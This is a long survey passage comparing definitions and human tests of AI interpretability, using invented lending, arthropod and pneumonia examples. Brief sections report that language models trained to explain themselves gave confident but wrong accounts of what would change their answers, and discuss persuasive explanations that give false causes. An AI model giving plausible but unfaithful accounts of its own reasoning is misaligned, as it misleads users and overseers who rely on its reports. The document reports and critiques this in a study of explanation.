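Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tests for human-grounded studies, all of which can be illustrated with an invented lending model. The model gives an applicant two points for each year in their current job, subtracts three for each late payment, and approves the loan if the total is at least four. The explanation is a statement of this rule.

A forced-choice test measures how good an explanation seems to people by showing them two and asking them to choose the better one. They might see the rule beside a sentence stating that the model rewards stability and reliability. Some would probably prefer the sentence, although they couldn't use it to work out any of the model's decisions.

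In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. An applicant with four years in a job and two late payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the model rejects her and the correct answer is "reject". Participants who think she deserves the loan should still give that answer, because the researcher compares their answers with the model's output, not with the right decision.

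In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and have to say what would change it. The applicant would get the loan with one fewer late payment (8 − 3 = 5) or one more year at the job (10 − 6 = 4). Later researchers often use the term for a different task, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes. There, the researcher changes the input and the participant predicts the new output, for example whether the model would approve the same applicant with only one late payment.

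Both simulation tests measure whether people can anticipate the model's behaviour, which is only one kind of understanding. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) distinguishes functional understanding, which is enough to use something, from structural understanding of how and why it works. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb. A structural understanding includes knowing that the switch closes an electrical circuit, and it can be applied to other circuits. Either kind would be enough to pass a forward simulation test on the switch.

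### What people could predict

People can pass a simulation test without doing better at the task itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants in each group could see the model's weights, and the rest saw it as a black box. On typical apartments both models gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed.

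In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then predicted the model's output for others. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the most accurate predictions. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights, although the researchers had not planned this last comparison.

Participants then saw the model's actual prediction and estimated the price themselves. On typical apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it. But people who could see the simple model's weights followed it no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was much too high, and people who could see the weights corrected it less than people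 who could not.

The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States. They suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out which apartments were unusual. The participants were laypeople working with a linear model, so the findings may not apply to professionals or to neural networks. But they are a reason not to treat success in forward simulation as evidence that an explanation will help people do their work.

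More recent studies suggest that the best explanation depends on the test. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to simulate small neural networks that classified wines by quality or mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The explanation was a decision tree (rules), a linear model (weights) or a mixture of the two. Participants completed 40 rounds of forward simulation, some with the explanation in view and some from memory, and then 40 rounds in which they had to change one attribute to reverse the network's output. The main differences were:

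| Test | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, mushrooms, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Forward simulation, wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Counterfactual simulation, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Random guessing would give 50% in forward simulation. People followed a tree well while they could see it but had trouble remembering it, whereas people given weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them. Counterfactual simulation was harder than forward simulation because people had to reason backwards from the result they wanted. The scores also come from a selected group, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check. These were nearly half of the people who tried to take part, and the explanations may not have been understandable to them.

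Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers to yes-or-no questions. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a modified question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car rather than an ordinary car. They predicted first without the explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

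The gain in accuracy is so small that it might come from a second look at the question. The gain in confidence is more worrying. Hong and Roth describe participants who abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Their questions also depend on factual knowledge, which may have limited the benefit. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Limpijankit and colleagues, who found that explanations help more with tasks that require skill than with tasks that require knowledge.

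Because studies with people are slow, researchers increasingly use language models in place of the participants. When Hong and Roth tested both, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model, about 15 for a stronger one, and two for the volunteers. The comparison is rough, because the models worked through more questions and more kinds of explanation. But on the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* adds that language models can bypass the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires that explanations be understandable "to a human", so showing that an explanation helps a language model is not enough to meet it.

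### How few researchers test on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how many papers report such tests. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research literature. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team read those, excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 reported some kind of test with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

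The 0.7% figure is better read as a minimum, since the true share is probably a good deal higher. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, and a paper can report a user study without using one of the search terms in its abstract. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the search may be imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. However, they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which had evaluated explanations with users. A firmer result is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers with human-testing terms in the title or abstract (46%) had not tested their method on anyone.

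Doshi-Velez and Kim allow researchers to rely on earlier human studies of the same kind of model, so they would excuse some of the papers that did not test their methods on people. They would be less likely to accept some of the reasons Suh and colleagues found for not testing, such as the claim that a method is explainable by design. Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Some researchers simply asked participants whether the method was explainable, or asked them to choose between its explanation and one with grammatical errors.

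### Whether the definition is circular

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability using the word "explain", but concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". *XAI Handbook* (2021) includes a table of definitions from the literature, which lists one from Doshi-Velez and Kim for "interpretation" but none for "explanation". Merriam-Webster defines explaining as making something "plain or intelligible". With that meaning, interpretability is the ability to make a system intelligible, and someone who didn't already know what "interpretable" meant would learn very little from the definition.

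Doshi-Velez and Kim say that evaluation will supply operational definitions, which define a thing by how it is measured. In an earlier talk, *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared the demand for interpretability to a demand for "good predictions", which is also vague but which researchers can replace with something measurable, such as average accuracy on new data. The 2017 paper proposes a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method of explanation and a score in each cell for how well the method worked. One cell might record how much a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. An algorithm could then look for patterns in the scores, such as groups of tasks that need the same kind of explanation.

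This answers the charge that the definition is empty, because a researcher can run a forward simulation test without first defining explanation. But someone has to decide which tests belong in the table, and that decision depends on an idea of what an explanation is. The tests can also disagree. Among the apartment models, the simple one with visible weights was the easiest to predict, yet people followed it no more closely than a black box and were worse at correcting its large mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as a property that nobody can measure directly and that affects several kinds of behaviour in different ways. This view suits experimental work, but it means that no single score can settle whether a model is interpretable. The proposed table would also need many studies of real applications, and the count by Suh and colleagues suggests these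 are scarce.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, avoid the circle with a definition that does not mention explanation. They consider a model *m*, a user whose reasoning they represent as a function *h*, and a translation *τ* between the model's terms and the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input *x*,

*τ*(*m*(*x*)) = *h*(*τ*(*x*))

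On the left, the model computes an output and someone translates it into the user's terms. On the right, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer. If the two results match for every input, the user can always predict the model's output, so the definition amounts to perfect forward simulation. If they match only for some inputs, Barbiero and colleagues call the model partially interpretable.

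This is hard to check, because a user who succeeds on 40 test cases may fail on the next. Even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels can form 2¹⁰⁰ different images, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues propose building models that first reduce the input to a few concepts the user knows, which leaves far fewer combinations to check.

### Whether the explanation has to be true

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition does not require an explanation to be true of the system, a property Kulesza and colleagues call soundness. But Doshi-Velez and Kim's case for interpretability depends on soundness. They write that "if the system can explain its reasoning, we then can verify" whether the reasoning meets standards such as safety and fairness. If the explanation gives reasons the system did not use, checking them does not show whether the system's actual reasoning meets those standards.

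In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) replied within the year that human evaluation could make explanations less accurate. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its form allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the user. People understand and trust models more when these match their expectations. If researchers keep the explanations that score best with users, they may select for agreement with what users already believe, including their mistakes.

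Only some of the tests make up for the missing condition. Forced choice does not, because people choose the explanation they like. What people find convincing is also a poor guide to whether the model is right. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

Simulation tests do penalise some false explanations. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their own behaviour and asked other models to predict that behaviour using the explanations. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, but these were often wrong, and the stronger predictors did worse with the explanations than without them.

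But a false explanation can pass if it leads to the right predictions. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes, but people are told it uses income. If all the low-income applicants in the test live in the same few postcodes, people who believe the explanation will predict every decision correctly. A counterfactual test would expose the error only if it included an applicant with a higher income and the same postcode.

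In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study, for example, the surrogate trees and linear models gave the same output as the neural network in 90% of the test cases, so a participant who applied one perfectly would have scored 90% in forward simulation, even though the network did not calculate its answers that way. Following the surrogate was less reliable in counterfactual simulation, because a participant could move an attribute just past the tree's threshold, as the explanation implied, and still fail if the network's threshold was somewhere else. The low counterfactual scores therefore reflect both participants' mistakes and the surrogates' inaccuracy, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

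Herman proposes measuring the two separately. A researcher would first produce the most faithful explanation possible in a given form, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and compare it with the model without involving users. The researcher would then simplify the tree, perhaps to ten levels, and test that version on people. Readers could then see how much accuracy was lost through the simplification and how much understanding was gained.

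## Miller: interpretability as an observer's understanding of causes

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition leaves open what a person has to understand about a system. Miller is more specific, measuring a model's interpretability by how well "an observer can understand the cause of a decision". The definition comes from a survey of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, for which Miller reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation. It would be hard to apply without the rest of the survey, because almost any decision has many causes and the definition does not specify which ones the observer must understand.

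Miller wrote the survey because AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The people who know a model best are poorly placed to judge what would help a layperson, and in *Explainable AI* (2017) Miller and colleagues compare this to inmates running an asylum. They also checked the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI and found that the papers typically did not cite or build on social science, though they call this small sample merely illustrative.

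### From "operations" to "the cause of a decision"

Miller credits the definition to Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, but they worded it differently. Rogha (2023), in *Explain To Decide*, quotes them as saying that systems are interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human". Miller changed this yes-or-no condition to a matter of degree and, more importantly, replaced the system's operations with the cause of a decision.

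The two definitions can give opposite results. Nobody can understand all the operations of a decision tree with five thousand questions, so it fails Biran and Cotton's condition. But *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) points out that a reader can ignore most of a large tree when a single rule is responsible for the prediction in question. In that case, the tree does well on Miller's definition. The reverse can happen with a naive Bayes email sorter. Someone may know exactly how it multiplies the probabilities of words and still not know why it put a particular message in the hockey folder.

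Miller kept Biran and Cotton's distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is good, which may not be the reasons the system made it. If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode and the bank then points to her debts, it has justified the rejection without explaining it. According to *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), Biran and Cotton concluded that a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable.

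Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably but, following Lipton, reserves "explanation" for post hoc explanations. An explanation is one way for an observer to understand a decision. Designers can also make the decisions themselves easier to understand, so a short decision tree can be highly interpretable without any explanation.

Later authors differ in how they word the sentence and whom they credit. *XAI Handbook* prints Miller's wording in quotation marks as Biran and Cotton's. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) credits both papers with a version about "the causes of a prediction". In Christoph Molnar's online textbook, the chapter *Interpretability* changes "an observer" to "a human". *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) credits that version to Lipton as well as Miller, although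 Lipton complained that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning.

These slips do little harm, but crediting Miller with someone else's definition changes the test for interpretability. Directly after Miller's definition, Molnar gives a second one: interpretability is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. Molnar correctly attributes it to Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, but other authors sometimes credit it to Miller. The mistake is easy to make from a source like Sokol's slides *Defining Explainability*, which show both definitions without attribution. People can predict a result without understanding its cause, as in the case of the lender whose model used postcodes when people believed it used income.

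### Three conditions for a cause

Most theories of causation that Miller surveys rely on counterfactuals. On these theories, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. People seem to reason this way even about simple physical events. Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that they looked along the path one ball would have taken.

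For AI researchers, Miller recommends a formal version by Halpern and Pearl. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with functions that determine the values of some from the values of others. In Miller's informal summary, a set of events is the actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both really happened.
2. If the events had gone differently in some way, the outcome would not have happened.
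3. The set contains no irrelevant events.

Miller's running example is a hypothetical program that classifies photographs of arthropods for entomologists. These are three of the features it can use:

| Feature | Spider | Beetle | Bee | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Eyes | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Wings | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a photograph "spider" only if all three features match, and it gives this label to an animal with eight legs, eight eyes and no wings. Having eight legs is an actual cause of the label because the animal does have eight legs, it would not have received the label with six, and the cause has no part that could be left out. For the same reasons, its eight eyes and its lack of wings are each an actual cause. Eight legs and eight eyes together are not an actual cause, because either is enough without the other. Miller calls a set like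 this, which meets only the first two conditions, a sufficient cause.

Now suppose that the program works differently and chooses the type that matches the most features. With six legs, the animal would still match "spider" on two features and every other type on only one, so the label would stay the same. Someone would have to change two features to alter it, for example by giving the animal six legs and two wings. On Miller's summary, the actual cause is then a pair of features and not the legs alone. (Halpern and Pearl's full definition is more permissive. It allows other variables to change during the test, so each feature could count separately.)

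Both programs would classify every animal in the table correctly, so even an entomologist who knows all about spiders cannot tell from a label whether the animal's eight legs caused the program to assign it. That depends on how the program works. Applying Miller's definition therefore requires accurate information about the system, even though the definition is human-centred.

Researchers who answer "why this prediction?" don't always mean this kind of cause. *No silver bullet* looks for a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the others, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. The second requirement resembles Halpern and Pearl's third condition, but the two approaches give different answers. For the program that requires every feature to match, only the full set of legs, eyes and wings guarantees "spider", although changing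 any one of them would have prevented it. An observer who hears "because it has eight legs" learns one feature that could have changed the label, but not which features were enough to produce it.

### How people choose among the causes

Miller's best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, which Miller calls the foil, even if they leave the foil unstated. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but it doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

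The foil can make the answer much shorter. To explain in full why the program labelled an animal a beetle, someone would have to mention everything that distinguishes beetles from all the other types. To explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider", Miller argues, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Six legs don't make it a beetle, since bees and flies have six as well, but the questioner did not ask about bees or flies. A different foil calls for a different feature:

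| Question | Answer from the table |
|---|---|
| Why a beetle rather than a spider? | It has six legs, not eight |
| Why a beetle rather than a fly? | It has two eyes, not five |
| Why a bee rather than a fly? | It has four wings, not two |

The number of legs is enough to distinguish a beetle from a spider, but so is the number of eyes or wings. The short answer, "because it has six legs", is also complete only if the program treats that one difference as decisive. The program that counts matches would still choose "beetle" over "spider" if only the legs changed. For that program, the answer correctly states a difference between the two types but gives only part of the reason for the label.

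Miller reports that some philosophers, including Van Bouwel and Weber, reject the idea that every why-question has an implied foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think people also ask plain questions about a single fact out of curiosity, and that answering these requires an unbroken causal chain. They think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. On this view, many of the questions users put to AI systems would still be contrastive. In practice, it is difficult to find out what the user expected. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to know why the bank didn't approve her or why it approved her neighbour instead.

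Explanations are also selective. People rarely expect to hear every cause of an event, and they choose one or two, partly influenced by cognitive biases. An adult can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing the causes back to the Big Bang. Kulesza and colleagues found that people learned more about a music recommender from more complete explanations, which seems to conflict with this finding. However, their participants spent a whole session learning how the system worked, and someone who wants to know about one surprising decision may be satisfied with much less.

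The third finding is that causes explain better than probabilities. Miller accepts that probability and truth matter, but argues that a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with it. In his arthropod example, he imagines a user asking the program how it knows that spiders have eight legs. It replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". This generalisation doesn't explain why spiders have eight legs, but it is the reason the program connects eight legs with spiders. A trained model gets its rules from such regularities, so designers who avoided statistics altogether would sometimes have to leave out the cause.

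Finally, explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another, usually in conversation, and chooses what to say based on what the listener seems to believe. In Miller's dialogue, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it classifies only arthropods. No designer could have anticipated every such objection in a single printed explanation. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* quotes a stronger version of this view from Mueller and colleagues, who hold that whether a text is an explanation depends on how it interacts with the reader's knowledge, situation and goals, and is not a property of the text itself.

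Most of the evidence for these findings comes from people explaining things to other people. To apply it to machines, Miller relies on an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. This is plausible for someone conversing with a program, but less obvious for a doctor reading a risk score, who may treat the program as a measuring instrument.

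### Which cause counts

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk shows how many causes a single decision can have. If a doctor asks why the model gave a particular patient a low risk of death, all of these answers are true:

| Kind of cause | Answer |
|---|---|
| Input feature | The patient has asthma |
| What the model learned | It lowers its estimate for patients with asthma |
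| Training data | Asthmatic patients had died less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively |
| Designers' choice | They trained the model to predict deaths under the usual treatment, not the danger without it |

Changing any of these could have changed the prediction, so all four can meet the counterfactual condition. Miller's definition refers to "the cause" as if there were only one, and researchers have specified which cause they mean in different ways.

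Many methods explain a model's output by its input features. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) calls such attribution a key tool, but argues that the usual methods look mainly at how inputs correlate with outputs and often produce unreliable results. *Explaining Explanations in AI* uses Miller's arthropod example to show another problem. Someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will not change their mind if told it has three wings, since it may have lost one. If it has two, it may well be a fly. To believe it was a spider, they would need to see both eight legs and no wings. A method that gives each feature a single weight cannot represent these judgements, because the effect of each wing depends on how many other wings and legs there are.

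Others look for the cause inside the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a field whose researchers want falsifiable explanations of a network's internal causal mechanisms. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) objects that explanation cannot require this kind of knowledge, because people have always explained their actions without knowing anything about the neural structure of their brains. But the reasons people give may not be the causes of what they did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that people don't necessarily have access to the processes behind their decisions, and can give a coherent and convincing account that does not represent them.

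*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, rather than a record of the activity that produced it. That may be what people want, but in Miller's terms such reasons are a justification, and they help an observer understand the cause of the answer only if they also played a part in producing it.

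*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* starts from Miller's definition and argues that the causes of a prediction are all of the model's assumptions and nothing else. This sets a very high standard for interpretability. Experts can often connect a change in an assumption to a change in the outcome, but for most modern scientific models even the best experts cannot predict most outcomes without a computer.

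Knowing a model's training data and its designers' choices may not be enough to work out what else caused its decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that two equally accurate models can produce contradictory attributions for the same input. If a hospital trained its pneumonia model twice, one version might rely on asthma and the other on something correlated with it, such as an inhaler prescription. A doctor who knew how the hospital trained the model would still not know which version had assessed the patient.

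Miller's own survey offers the best reply to this: the foil often determines which cause the observer wants. Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts between properties, objects and times, and each calls for a different explanation in the pneumonia case. If the doctor asks why this patient has a low score while a similar patient has a high one, the answer is asthma. If she asks why the patient's score is low today but was high last month, the answer may be that the hospital has retrained the model. If she asks why the score is low rather than high, as her medical training led her to expect, only the history of aggressive treatment will resolve her confusion.

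This makes the definition usable, but it also means that a model has no single degree of interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues similarly, though for different reasons, that the best explanation depends on the concepts people start with and what they want to do with the explanation. A researcher who reports that a model is interpretable in Miller's sense should therefore state who the observers were and what they asked.

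### One decision or the whole model

Miller concentrates on "everyday" explanations, which address why a particular event or decision occurred, and says little about general relationships. Miller argues that users lose trust when they cannot understand behaviour they have observed, rather than when they lack a general theory of the system. This may be true of users, but it is less convincing for regulators.

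Suppose a lender rejects anyone who has lived at their current address for less than three years, and gives this explanation to a thousand rejected applicants. The explanation is true and they all understand it, so each decision is highly interpretable to the person it affects. But the most important fact about the model is that it excludes almost everyone who has recently arrived in the country, and only someone who can compare many decisions could notice this. *Explaining Explanations in AI* argues more generally that an explanation of one decision is not evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable.

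Molnar extends the definition to whole models by calling one model more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to comprehend. That doesn't help here, because each of the lender's decisions is already easy to comprehend on its own. A regulator could instead ask why the lender rejects recent arrivals more often than other people. This is a valid contrastive question, but the answer would explain a pattern of decisions, while Miller's definition is about the cause of a single decision.

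In practice the boundary is less strict. Miller regards learning as the main function of explanation, and cites the psychologist Heider's view that people want explanations to form a stable picture they can use for prediction and control. Someone who properly understands one decision will usually pick up part of the general rule as well, though she can still generalise wrongly from a true explanation. An entomologist who learns that the arthropod program chose "spider" because of eight legs might guess that it would make the same choice for a scorpion, which also has eight legs and no wings. She would be right if the program counted matches, but if it required every feature to match, she would be wrong about any scorpion that didn't have exactly eight eyes.

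### Convincing people of the wrong cause

One passage in Miller's survey seems to allow misleading explanations. Miller writes that if the aim is to make people trust a system, persuading them that a decision is right could sometimes matter more than "actually transferring the true cause". It might then be better to give a less likely explanation that people find more convincing, at least if this leads them to act in some positive way.

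The passage is about explanation, though, and Miller's definition is about interpretability. Suppose most of the spiders in the training photographs were on webs, and the program learned to detect webs. If its explanation for the label "spider" is that the animal has eight legs, the entomologist will probably be convinced, because the animal does have eight legs and she would have identified it the same way. But the program would also have labelled a beetle on a web "spider", so the number of legs fails the second condition for a cause. She has accepted an explanation without understanding the cause of the decision, unless a false belief can count as understanding. On the ordinary reading of "understanding", the program is no more interpretable to her than before.

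Miller recognises that in such a case the explainer wants trust, while the person receiving the explanation wants to understand. The definition measures interpretability by that person's understanding. Unlike Kulesza and colleagues' principle, it does not require designers to give true explanations, so a company could mislead its users while accepting that its system scored badly on interpretability.

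The company could also easily miss the bad score, because Miller provides no test of understanding. If researchers asked the entomologist whether she understood the decision, she would say yes. It would be better to ask her what change to the photograph would have changed the label, then make that change and run the program again. This is close to the counterfactual simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested, and it would expose the mistake when someone removed two of the legs and the label stayed the same.

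### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller later questioned whether explaining a system's decision is the right way to help people make their own. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that the usual approach of giving people a recommendation and explaining it has not worked as its designers hoped. Some people ignore the recommendations because they don't trust them, others follow them even when they are wrong, and many don't engage with the explanations enough to make better decisions. Miller also thinks that a recommendation takes control away from the person and doesn't fit how people make decisions, which is by considering several possibilities and looking for evidence about each.

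Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", is a program that gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and need not recommend any of them. An entomologist who suspects that an animal is a spider would see which features support that idea and which count against it, and could then check "beetle" in the same way. This leaves less room for persuasion, because there is no recommendation to justify and the program must also show the unfavourable evidence.

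Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is:

weight = log [ Pr(*e* | *h*) / Pr(*e* | not *h*) ]

The fraction is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose eight legs are visible in 95% of photographs of spiders and 5% of photographs of other arthropods. The ratio is 19, and its natural logarithm is about 2.9, so eight legs count strongly in favour of "spider". A feature that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and a weight of zero, and one that is rarer among spiders has a negative weight.

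In experiments, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the program with this approach than when the program gave a recommendation or showed only an explanation. Compared with recommendations, the approach also slightly increased how often people failed to rely on the program when they should have. The results are encouraging, but Miller helped run the study, and the idea needs tests by other groups and with professionals making their usual decisions.

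The original definition is still needed for evaluative AI, because the weights it gives to evidence also come from a model. A version trained on the pneumonia data would present asthma as evidence that a patient was in little danger. A doctor might notice this more easily in a list of evidence than behind a single score, but she would still have to find out what had caused it to know whether to disregard it.

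## Cases on which the three definitions disagree

The three definitions agree on many systems. If a bank prints a five-question decision tree in full and marks one applicant's answers on it, the printout is accurate and readable, and it lets her see why the bank rejected her. The definitions disagree when one of these qualities is missing. The five cases below are invented, and all concern a bank that uses a model to approve or reject loans.

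### Five cases at a bank

Suppose first that the bank uses a neural network and answers a rejected applicant by sending her a printout of every weight in it. Even with only a million weights, reading one per second would take her more than eleven days without a break. The printout does well on two of Kulesza and colleagues' principles, because every number is true of the network (sound) and none is missing (complete). Every applicant would receive the same pages, so they don't yet explain her own rejection, but the bank could add the arithmetic for her application. The printout already fails the principle "Don't overwhelm", and this addition would make it longer. It also fails Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, because a human can't understand its terms. On Miller's definition, she understands almost nothing about the cause of the decision, although the printout contains it. An expert would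 hardly do better by reading it. Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that nobody can understand a network's specific decisions by examining its weights, structure and training data.

Now suppose the bank trains a short decision tree to imitate the network and shows her the tree as the network's reasons. The two agree on 90% of applications. For Kulesza and colleagues this explanation is unsound because it describes a different model, and even when the tree's decision matches the network's, the reasons may differ. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition does not require soundness. The tree meets their definition because people can follow it and, if they apply it correctly, predict 90% of the network's decisions.

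Under Miller's definition, whether the tree explains a decision depends on the applicant. Suppose the tree rejects anyone with more than two late payments, and an applicant has three. She has learned a real cause of her rejection if the network would have approved her with two, but not if it ignored her late payments and rejected her because of her postcode. The 90% figure doesn't measure how often either happens, because it counts matching decisions regardless of the reasons for them.

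In the third case, the bank replaces the network with the scorecard used earlier to illustrate forward simulation, which adds points for years in the current job and subtracts them for late payments. The bank publishes the scorecard but sends applicants only the decision. The arrangement fails Kulesza and colleagues' definition, which requires an explanation of each prediction, though the bank could easily fix that by printing the sum on every letter. The scorecard passes Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition because anyone can read it. It also does well on Miller's, since Miller counts explanation as only one way to reach understanding, and an applicant can add up her own points and see what would have changed the decision.

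The fourth case is a mortgage broker who has watched the bank's network for years and noticed that it rejects almost everyone who rents. The network has no information about housing, but it uses debts and savings, which in this town happen to differ between renters and owners. The broker predicts 19 out of 20 decisions correctly. But if a client asked how to get approved, she would recommend buying a house, and the mortgage would add to the client's debts. She has a poor understanding of what causes the decisions, so the network is not very interpretable to her by Miller's definition. It is highly interpretable to her by the definition from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, which measures only how consistently a person can predict the result.

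Under Kulesza and colleagues' definition, the bank gets no credit for the broker's success, because it explained nothing to her. She would score well on Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation test, but the network does not meet their definition, because nobody has explained or presented it to her. Her score would show only that the network's decisions are easy to guess, which is why a simulation study needs a comparison group that receives no explanation.

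The broker has only a functional understanding of the network, which Páez warns against relying on because a pattern in past data may not last. If well-off renters moved into the town, the broker's predictions would start to fail and she wouldn't know why. But being told the cause is not quite enough for understanding either. In Páez's example, someone knows why the earth is warming, having often heard that greenhouse gases cause it, but doesn't understand why, because they have no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped.

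In the last case, an applicant and the engineer who built the bank's model read the same page. It gives the exact formula of a logistic regression model, with inputs such as "revolving utilisation", the share of a credit limit that someone is using. The engineer understands the page, but the applicant does not. The page is equally sound and complete for both readers, because soundness and completeness depend on how it compares with the model. It overwhelms only the applicant, but she is the end user whom Kulesza and colleagues have in mind. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, the model is interpretable to the engineer but not to the applicant. Taken literally, their phrase "to a human" would let the bank call its model interpretable because its own staff can read it.

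Under Miller's definition, the two readers have different degrees of understanding, and the engineer does not necessarily understand more than the applicant on every question. If the applicant's utilisation jumped because another bank cut her card's limit, she may know this when the engineer does not.

| Case | Kulesza and colleagues | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printout of all the weights | Sound and complete, but overwhelming | No | Almost no understanding |
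| Tree that matches the network 90% of the time | No, because it is unsound | Yes | Depends on whether the tree names what made the difference |
| Published scorecard with no explanation | No, because nobody explains the prediction | Yes | High |
| Broker's rule of thumb | No | No by the wording, though she would pass forward simulation | Low |
| One formula, two readers | Equally accurate for both, but overwhelms the applicant | Yes for the engineer, no for the applicant | High for the engineer, low for the applicant |

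### What the verdicts depend on

The scorecard divides the definitions because they assess different things. Kulesza and colleagues assess an explanation that someone gives, and here there isn't one. The other two definitions can be met without one. The remaining disagreements come from further differences:

| | Kulesza and colleagues | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | The explanation a user receives | A system's ability to explain or present | What an observer can understand |
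| Test of success | Comparison with the model | People's performance with the explanation | None given |
| Scope | Each prediction, with the rest of the model as background | One decision or the whole model | One decision |
| Scale | Degrees of soundness and completeness | Worded as an ability, measured by scores | A matter of degree |
| Audience | The end user | A human | An observer |

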